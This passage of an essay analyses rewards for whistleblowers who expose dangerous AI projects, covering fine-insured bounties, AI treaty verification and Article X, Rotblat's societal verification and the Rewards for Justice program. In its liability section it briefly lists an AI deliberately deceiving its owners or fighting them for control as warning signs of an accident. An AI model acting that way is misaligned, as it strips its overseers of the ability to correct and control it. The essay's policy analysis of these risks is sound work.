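| Who can claim? | Anyone with original information, apart from excluded groups | The first person to prove the violation |
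| Who decides whether to bring a case? | The agency | The claimant |
| Who sets the amount? | The agency, from 10 to 30% of the money collected | The law, in advance |
| Who pays for the investigation? | The agency | The claimant |
| What if the violator is poor? | The informant gets little or nothing | The insurer pays, if there is one |

Relators under the False Claims Act also bring their own cases, but officials can have those cases dismissed, as they did with Brook Jackson's, and the bounty scheme wouldn't allow that. The drawback for an insider is the cost of proving her case. Hanson suggests that she could sell her information to a professional bounty hunter. This would help if she had no savings, but the hunter would keep part of the fine and she might still have to testify.

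Insurance solves the problem of violators who can't pay their fines only if they buy it, and a shell company set up to break the law probably wouldn't. Hanson would make going without insurance a serious crime, punished by something other than a fine. Extinction Bounties leaves open whether cover should be compulsory. *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes jail for offenders who run out of money, which may well deter people but wouldn't provide the money to pay the informant.

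### A rule that a court can apply

Like any other award, a bounty can be paid only if someone has broken a rule. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* would leave that rule "a little fuzzy". Existing models would generally be legal, but training a more powerful one probably wouldn't be.

This reply fails because a new model may be better than existing ones at programming and worse at chemistry, and a judge would have no way to decide whether it was more powerful. Bounty hunters with $10 million at stake will sue over borderline cases that an agency could leave alone, so insurers would have to charge every developer close to the legal limit.

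A law could instead ban anyone from using more than a fixed amount of computation to train a model without a license. This would suit bounties far better than a vague rule, because courts could check compliance from chip records and electricity bills. But the limit would cover some harmless models, and someone would have to keep revising it as developers learned to do more with less computation.

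Hanson's own proposal for AI avoids the problem by leaving out bounty hunters. In *Foom Liability* he considers an AI that improves itself so fast that its owners lose control. He would make developers pay for smaller accidents that resemble this one, even if they had been careful, and require them to insure against the cost. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident. The signs include deliberate deception by the AI and fighting its owners for control. If H and M are both $1 million and F is 2, an accident with four warning signs costs the developer $32 million. A court would find it easier to judge an accident than a forecast. But somebody has to be harmed first, and a colleague who exposes a dangerous project early earns nothing.

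### Fake evidence, moles and hush money

A forger with a 5 percent chance of fooling the court and winning a $10 million bounty could expect $500,000 on average. Hanson answers that courts should stay skeptical and punish fakery severely. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* adds that bounty hunters earn nothing without a conviction, which should discourage baseless claims but not a forger who expects to win. The insurer is a better safeguard, since it stands to lose $10 million and can afford experts to examine the evidence. This safeguard mostly works for insured developers, although they would pay for the experts through their premiums.

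Entrapment is harder to prevent. Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* describes a "mole" who joins a banned project to expose it, and warns that his reputation would suffer. A mole who only gathers evidence may do some good, but a mole could also talk hesitant colleagues into going ahead, and a bounty of several million dollars would make up for a damaged reputation. The law would need to deny bounties to anyone who planned or encouraged the violation, as the car safety law denies awards to people who deliberately cause one.

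Paying out the whole fine also creates a loophole. A developer could break the law and arrange for a friend to prove it first. The friend would collect $10 million and give it to the developer, who would profit if an insurer had paid the fine. Extinction Bounties presents paying a bounty to yourself as an advantage because it encourages offenders to confess. That might be true of a one-time amnesty, but a permanent rule would destroy the deterrent. Hanson would pay no bounty to offenders who turn themselves in. He would also keep the bounty below the fine, so with a $2 million bounty, the scheme would cost $8 million.

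A bounty below the fine invites hush money. In an example from *Extinction Bounties*, a lab faces a $50 million fine, and the bounty hunter would receive $10 million of it. If the lab pays him $15 million to keep quiet, both gain. Hanson replies that the lab can't be sure nobody else has the evidence, or that the hunter won't come back for more. He would also restrict contact between hunters and insurers where the gap between bounty and fine is large. In *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers* he recommends keeping the two amounts close together, which prevents most hush money but makes the trick with the friend cheap again. Any law would have to balance these two problems, and there is no evidence yet on what size of gap would do that best.

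### Waiting for a bigger fine

Hanson admits that a bounty hunter who sees a crime coming may wait for it to happen. He would leave prevention to the insurers, which is reasonable as long as they still have something to gain from preventing crimes. Once the crime has happened, a single fixed fine encourages colleagues to report it quickly.

But a single fine of $10 million is less than a day's revenue for a company with $5 billion in annual sales. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* therefore considers a fine of $1 million per person, which bounty hunters could claim again for each day the work continued. Daily fines make the penalty large enough to matter to a rich company, but they also make waiting profitable. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each day that somebody else will file first. A researcher who waits 20 days has a 36 percent chance of still being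 first, and could then claim $20 million for each colleague involved. Her expected payout is about $7.2 million per colleague, compared with $1 million if she files on the first day.

The law could remove most of a whistleblower's incentive to delay reporting by letting the fine keep growing but paying her only for the first few days after she had proof. Without such a limit, the delays could be long. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* presents Michael Bawduniak as a success story. He received about $266 million under the False Claims Act after spending seven years documenting secret payments to doctors by the drug company Biogen, and seven years would be far too long to leave a dangerous AI project running.

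### Researchers who can't trust each other

Extinction Bounties describes distrust as a benefit of bounties, which it praises for "turning your closest colleagues into your most terrifying enemies". Creating distrust is a fair aim for a secret project that everyone involved knows is illegal, but it would also harm lawful companies working close to the limit. Their engineers need to write down failed tests and ask each other whether a result looks dangerous. If every such note could become evidence in a $10 million case, engineers would write less down, and managers would tell fewer people about problems.

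Extinction Bounties concedes that the biggest concern may be scaring people away from useful research, including safety research. It proposes to address this by drafting the rule carefully, but it also wants the rule to stay fuzzy, and the two are hard to reconcile.

### Harm too large to insure

Hanson would set the fine at the harm done by one more crime, divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. If a crime does $1 million of harm and one offender in four gets caught, the fine is $4 million plus enforcement costs. Extinction Bounties values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million, so even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction counts as $82 billion of harm, and a one-in-ten chance as $8.2 quadrillion. The site accepts that nobody could pay fines on this scale, but argues that much smaller ones would deter researchers.

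The legal scholar Gabriel Weil says in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that nobody can sue after the end of the world, and that no plausible insurance policy could pay for a million deaths. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) also argues that traditional insurance can't handle the extreme risks of AI, and recommends catastrophe bonds instead.

These objections are strong against relying on damages after a disaster but weaker against bounties. A bounty system punishes the banned training run before anything goes wrong, and because the fine is fixed, the insurer knows the most it can lose. But premiums would then reflect the chance of conviction, not the danger. A harmless model slightly over the limit would cost as much to insure as one that could kill millions, if both violations were equally easy to prove. This contradicts the claim in Extinction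 Bounties that the fines would make developers bear the full risk they impose on everyone else.

With daily fines, the size of the total would again be a problem. At $1 million per person per day, a lab with 100 researchers would owe $3 billion after 30 days. Insurers would also have to cover deliberate acts, which liability policies usually exclude. If they kept that exclusion, the fine would go unpaid in the cases the law was meant for.

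### Projects that move abroad

A developer could escape the fine by moving to a country without bounties. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* proposes a treaty, a coalition of willing countries, or an American law that applies to foreigners who do business with Americans. The American law might work against a company with customers or assets in the United States, much as the ship pollution law works against owners whose ships dock there.

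Fine-insured bounties would do little about a foreign government's own AI project. Extinction Bounties argues that insurance would stop even states from using sovereign immunity, the rule that generally protects governments from being sued in another country's courts, to escape the fines. But a government that rejected the law would have no reason to buy the insurance.

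## Proposals to reward those who expose breaches of an AI treaty

Some researchers want governments to limit the most dangerous AI development by treaty, as they have limited nuclear weapons. Beri and Baker point out that a country could gain by cheating, because it would benefit from its rivals' restraint while continuing its own work. Paying informants would make cheating riskier. But if a government breaks the treaty, there may be no fine from which to pay a reward, and an insider who reports the breach may be committing treason.

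### Why verification plans count on insiders

Inspectors would probably start by counting chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them, and that much of the rest probably can be too. That leaves about a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Hiding even 100,000 chips would be difficult, but the study doesn't rule it out.

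Such a cluster would also need a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a determined government might be able to power a secret site without the public grid.

A government would find it hard to build and run a secret data center without involving people who could report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists people who would know something about such a site, including the engineers who train the model, the officials who ordered it, builders, guards, maintenance staff, chip and power suppliers, and the clerks who pay the bills. Precautions against satellites can add to the list. For example, a government that put its data center underwater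 might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds local residents who notice something odd.

Baker and colleagues count the people whom developers credited for some well-known models. OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. The paper doesn't estimate the smallest team that could run a secret project.

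If 287 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 94 percent. But a government can choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely. If only 30 such people know, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, the chance falls to 3 percent.

AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs. Baker and colleagues expect some human managers and data center staff to remain even if AI takes over the engineering. They suggest training the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the planned violation.

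A treaty that restricted research as well as large training runs would be harder to enforce, because a small group can test ideas without a huge data center. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects. It also suggests sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit researchers for an illegal project. Like rewards, stings would make it risky to trust a new colleague.

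### What Article X promises

The most detailed treaty text on AI informants is in a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and the treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building it. Article X covers informants and inspections.

The proposed treaty's whistleblower provision covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with important information, as long as they report in good faith and their information is credible. It also protects relatives and close associates who help the whistleblower or are in danger because of the report. Whistleblowers can report to the treaty's international agency, the ISIA, or to any member government.

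Whistleblowers can report actual, attempted or planned violations, such as hidden chips, undeclared data centers, banned training or research, and false declarations. Article X also covers activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, even if they don't break the treaty. This would protect the engineer discussed earlier, whose employer was about to do something dangerous but legal.

Member governments would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment, violence and the cancellation of visas. Contracts couldn't stop anyone from making a protected report. Governments would also have to offer informants and their families asylum or similar protection, supply travel documents and help arrange a safe journey. Mistreating an informant or revealing her identity without authorization would itself violate the treaty.

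That last rule may be the most useful, because outsiders could sometimes prove the mistreatment more easily than the original breach. A training run leaves few traces outside the building, but colleagues and relatives would notice if an engineer disappeared. A government could still claim that it had arrested her for something else.

The draft promises "protections, incentives, and assistance" but doesn't specify the amount of any payment, who would make it or on what conditions. An insider deciding whether to report a breach therefore couldn't estimate the award.

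A credible report can lead to a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected site at short notice:

1. A member government asks for an inspection, or the agency's analysts draw attention to a site.
2. The Executive Council decides by majority vote whether to inspect, seek more information or drop the matter.
3. The country where the site is located must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
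4. Inspectors whom both the accused government and the government that asked for the inspection have approved examine the site, and tell the council only what matters for the treaty.

The procedure would work well against hidden data centers, because twenty-four hours is too short to remove thousands of chips unnoticed. A small team doing secret research could erase its files in an afternoon, so the procedure would be less effective there. The accused government could also delay by objecting to inspectors, although the agency would try to prevent this by keeping lists of ones approved in advance.

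Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. The limit prevents harassment, but false reports could use up inspections that the agency needs for true ones.

### Giving every employee a chance to talk

An encrypted website is little help to an engineer whose government has put a camera above her desk and spyware on her computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building controlled by the inspecting side. The treaty would require governments and companies to send them, and every visit would last the same amount of time so that a long conversation wouldn't reveal an informant.

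Sending every employee would often be impractical, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000. Most visits would have to go to those likely to know something important. A government might leave people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with published research and social media, and test whether visitors knew what their jobs required. An impostor could also reveal the deception once inside.

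An employee can help even if she knows of no violation. Suppose a government declares that a cluster spent March training a weather model, and she remembers working on a language model there. Baker and colleagues would let her check the declaration on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. She could then report the mismatch without handing over code. The two sides would agree beforehand on what she could disclose, which should make the visits more acceptable to governments with secrets to protect.

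Whistleblowers are one of six largely independent layers of verification in this plan. The others are security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The technical layers still need a lot of development, whereas governments could set up a whistleblower program quickly. Informants could also expose tampering with the technical layers. One interviewee estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, so inspectors might be able to give many of the people capable of such tampering a chance to talk.

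Harack, Trager and colleagues are more doubtful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They describe a similar scheme in which people who know about a country's compliance regularly travel to a neutral site. An informant and her family might receive permanent sanctuary in a third country. To protect secrets, the scheme might even limit each visitor to a single yes-or-no answer and combine it with other people's answers before anyone saw the result.

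A yes-or-no answer gives inspectors little to act on. If 1,000 people answer and 1 percent press the wrong button out of spite or confusion, inspectors get ten false reports about a country that is complying with the treaty. An anonymous yes is also almost impossible to reward, because the agency can't tell who gave it or whether she knew anything. Letting her leave a sealed description of the site, to be opened only if enough other people answered yes, might solve both problems. However, her government would give up some of the secrecy that made the scheme acceptable.

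Harack and colleagues think the accused government has too many ways around such a program. It can keep the project secret from everyone who makes the visits, choose loyal people, privately threaten their families, or threaten to punish the whole group if anyone talks. They conclude that whistleblower programs can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but assume they won't work for militaries or secret government projects.

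Baker and colleagues also admit that money, asylum and training might not overcome a major effort to keep staff loyal and limit what each of them knows, so the two reports disagree less than they first seem to. A reward program would probably be good at exposing a company that cheated without its government's help, but much less reliable at exposing the government's own most secret project. It might still force that project to stay small, which would help if small projects were less dangerous.

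### When reporting is treason

If a company breaks the treaty, its government can fine it and pay the informant a share. But a government that ordered the violation won't fine itself, so there would be no fine to share. It also controls the police, the prosecutors and often the courts, and it can treat a report to foreigners as espionage.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, gave a British newspaper details and photographs of the country's secret weapons program in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, seized him and took him back to Israel, where he served 18 years in prison. A law guaranteeing him twice his lost pay would have done little to protect him from this.

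Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, wanted to change the law on treason. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require each country to make reporting violations both a right and a duty for its citizens. Telling an international agency about a secret bomb factory would become a legal obligation rather than a crime. Lewis Bohn, who had worked on the idea in the 1950s, wanted to go further by making it a crime not to report a violation and treating a government's failure to publicize the new law as a major violation.

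Rotblat thought that inspections could verify deep cuts in nuclear weapons but not abolition, because hiding even a few bombs could give a country enormous power. Inspectors and citizens together might come close enough to certainty. He also suggested that scientists keep a register of their colleagues and watch for anyone who changed jobs or stopped publishing without an obvious reason. The same signs might reveal a secret AI project, although many AI companies already publish little of their most important research.

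His main evidence that citizens would report their own governments was a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies. At least half of respondents in each country said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were more likely to say so, at 84 percent compared with 69 percent of other groups, but they made up only about 1.5 percent of the sample. Respondents risked nothing by saying yes, so the poll is better evidence of whether people approve of reporting than of whether they would risk prison to do it.

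A government willing to break a treaty may also ignore the law that protects informants. Rotblat's proposal is therefore strongest where judges are independent and officials can rely on the law to refuse an order. He expected much less from dictatorships, but thought that a few reports might be enough, and that international monitoring offices inside the country would make reporting easier. Bansak (2012) also found it hard to be fully confident in newer versions of the idea that use phones and social media. In 2017 the negotiators of a treaty banning nuclear weapons received a proposal for a "Rotblat clause", but the final text doesn't contain one.

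Rotblat accepted that rewards might sometimes help, but he thought that people should report out of moral obligation and that payment could encourage false reports. An insider's safety seems to matter more than the size of the reward. Suppose an engineer would need $20 million to accept a prison term, the chance that her government catches her is 30 percent, and her report has a 20 percent chance of earning a reward. Leaving aside her moral motive, she needs a reward of $30 million to break even. If a safe escape cuts the risk of prison to 5 percent, she needs only $5 million. The escape would have to include her family, or the government could threaten them after she left.

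### Who would pay

According to Rotblat, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1961 that the accused government pay the informant $1 million, tax free (around $11 million today), and get the money back if the information proved false. The violator would therefore fund the reward, but a government that is hiding a data center is unlikely to pay it.

Governments could instead pay deposits when they join the treaty. If 50 countries each put in $20 million, the fund would hold $1 billion, and a 4 percent return would pay for two $20 million awards a year. A country that broke the treaty would lose its deposit. The loss would hardly deter a large government, but the informant's reward wouldn't depend on that government's cooperation. The fund would need trustees whom the accused government couldn't overrule.

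A rival government could also pay. The United States has done something similar since 1984, when Congress created Rewards for Justice to pay for information about terrorists. According to the U.S. State Department's *Rewards for Justice Program*, the secretary of state can offer rewards for information that leads to an arrest or conviction, helps to locate a terrorist leader, disrupts terrorist finances or prevents an attack. Rewards don't depend on a fine, so the program can pay for prevention in a way that the SEC can't. It can also move informants and their families to safety, and keeps their identities secret, according to the US broadcaster VOA.

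In 2026 the program was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, including its facilities, equipment and personnel (Daryo's *US Offers Up to $20 Million Reward for Information* summarizes a report by Radio Azadi). An AI treaty would need something very similar, and the offer shows that a government is willing to promise large sums for secrets about another government's technology. The reward is small compared with the value of what it might reveal. If AI chips cost $30,000 each, 100,000 of them cost $3 billion, 150 times the maximum reward.

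| Date of count | Total paid | People paid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | More than $56 million | 35 | About $1.6 million |
| 2015 | Over $125 million | More than 80 | About $1.6 million |

The first row comes from USINFO (2004), a US government news service, and the second from The Christian Science Monitor's *US offers $20 million bounty for ISIS leaders. Does money really talk?* The program paid fewer than three people a year on average up to 2015, and the typical payment was far below the maximum offers reported in the news.

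Its successes include information that led American forces to Saddam Hussein's sons, Uday and Qusay, and help in arresting Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. These cases are good evidence that large rewards can produce valuable tips. The totals don't show how many informants would have come forward anyway, or how many offers went unanswered. AllGov's *Rewards for Justice* reports doubts about whether the tips are credible and whether money can overcome ethnic loyalties.

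The search for Osama bin Laden is a less encouraging precedent. The US government offered $25 million for him, and airline and pilots' groups added $2 million. But *Who Gets the $27 Million Reward Offered for Bin Laden's Capture* (Johnson 2011) cites intelligence officials who said that the key tips about his couriers came from detainees, some of whom interrogators had treated harshly. Bin Laden relied on a small group of loyal people, and a government would probably staff its most secret AI project the same way.

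Informants also have no guarantee of being paid. An investigating agency has to nominate them, a committee reviews the case, and the secretary of state decides. The law requires a report to Congress within 30 days of each payment, stating the amount, the recipient and the value of the information (OpenJurist's *22 USC 2708*). Congress can use these reports to check how the program treats informants, but future informants usually can't, because the reports can be classified.

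If a rival government pays the reward, the accused government will call the informant a paid spy, and neutral countries may believe it. Money from a common fund would look less like a bribe, but a rival with a good intelligence service may be better able to get the informant out alive.

### Curveball

In 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile biological weapons factories in Iraq. The Germans passed his reports to the United States, where officials knew him as Curveball and had almost no chance to question him themselves. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented his story to the United Nations Security Council as an eyewitness account. The United States invaded Iraq the next month and never found the factories. In 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had made them up.

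He said trucks drove in and out of a building, but satellite images showed a wall in the way. Some analysts decided that Iraq must have built the wall to fool satellites. Another defector seemed to support the story, but American officials had already labeled him a fabricator. A second source adds little if he is also lying, or if both sources heard the story from the same person.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the agency could discourage invented allegations by refusing to pay until it had independent confirmation. If an informant reports seeing 100,000 chips in a tunnel, the tunnel would need about 130 megawatts of power and a way to get rid of the heat, and inspectors can look for both. They can also compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, and ask other employees about the site without revealing what the informant said.

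But this rule alone wouldn't have stopped al-Janabi. He wanted asylum, which he received although nobody had confirmed his story, and he later said he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Article X also offers asylum, so it creates the same temptation. Making informants wait for protection until an inspection confirmed their claims would be worse, because the inspection might reveal who had talked. It would make more sense to give temporary protection to anyone with a plausible account, and to hold back the large reward and permanent residence until somebody confirmed the account. A person who told the truth about an abandoned project should still be able to stay.

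The greater mistake was to go to war on an unconfirmed report. Under Article X, a report leads first to an inspection, which does little harm if the informant is wrong. Sorting reports still matters because inspections are limited to 20. Suppose the agency receives 200 reports about different sites in one country, and ten are true. If it picks 20 at random, it finds one real violation on average. If satellite images and power records let it discard 90 percent of the false reports, 29 remain, including all ten true ones, and 20 inspections would find about seven violations.

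Rotblat foresaw that a government planning to cheat might flood the system with false reports to discredit it. He would have ignored anonymous reports, investigated the people who signed the others and punished deliberate lies. Ignoring anonymous reports goes too far for an AI treaty, since the best witnesses may be the ones who can't safely give their names. The agency could use an anonymous tip as a reason to look at satellite images, and ask for more evidence before using up an inspection.

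A government that had broken the treaty might refuse to let inspectors in, which would leave an honest informant's report unconfirmed. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat refusal as a violation. But a refusal may not always justify the full reward, because governments also refuse access to protect unrelated secrets. The agency could pay the informant part of the reward if other evidence supported her account, and the rest if proof emerged later.

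### One project and no outside regulator

Even without a treaty, an informant would face many of the same problems if a government merged its country's AI developers into a single project. The officials responsible for safety might answer to the same leader as the project's managers. Any fine would move money from one government account to another. An engineer who lost her job would have no other advanced AI developer in the country to work for, and secrecy laws could stop her from explaining why she had left.

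A legislature could set up an office outside the project, with its own budget, technical staff and power to see secret documents. The office could pay fixed rewards for confirmed reports of serious danger and report the payments privately to a committee, much as the State Department does for Rewards for Justice. This would work only if the legislature and the courts were strong enough to protect the office. If one leader controlled all these institutions, an insider would need help from abroad.

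A single project shared by many countries would remove even that option if every government had a stake in hiding the project's failures. Article X's rule that informants can go to any member government would help, because a manager would have to silence all the members instead of one. The members could also place the reward money with trustees before the project began, while they still distrusted one another enough to want informants.
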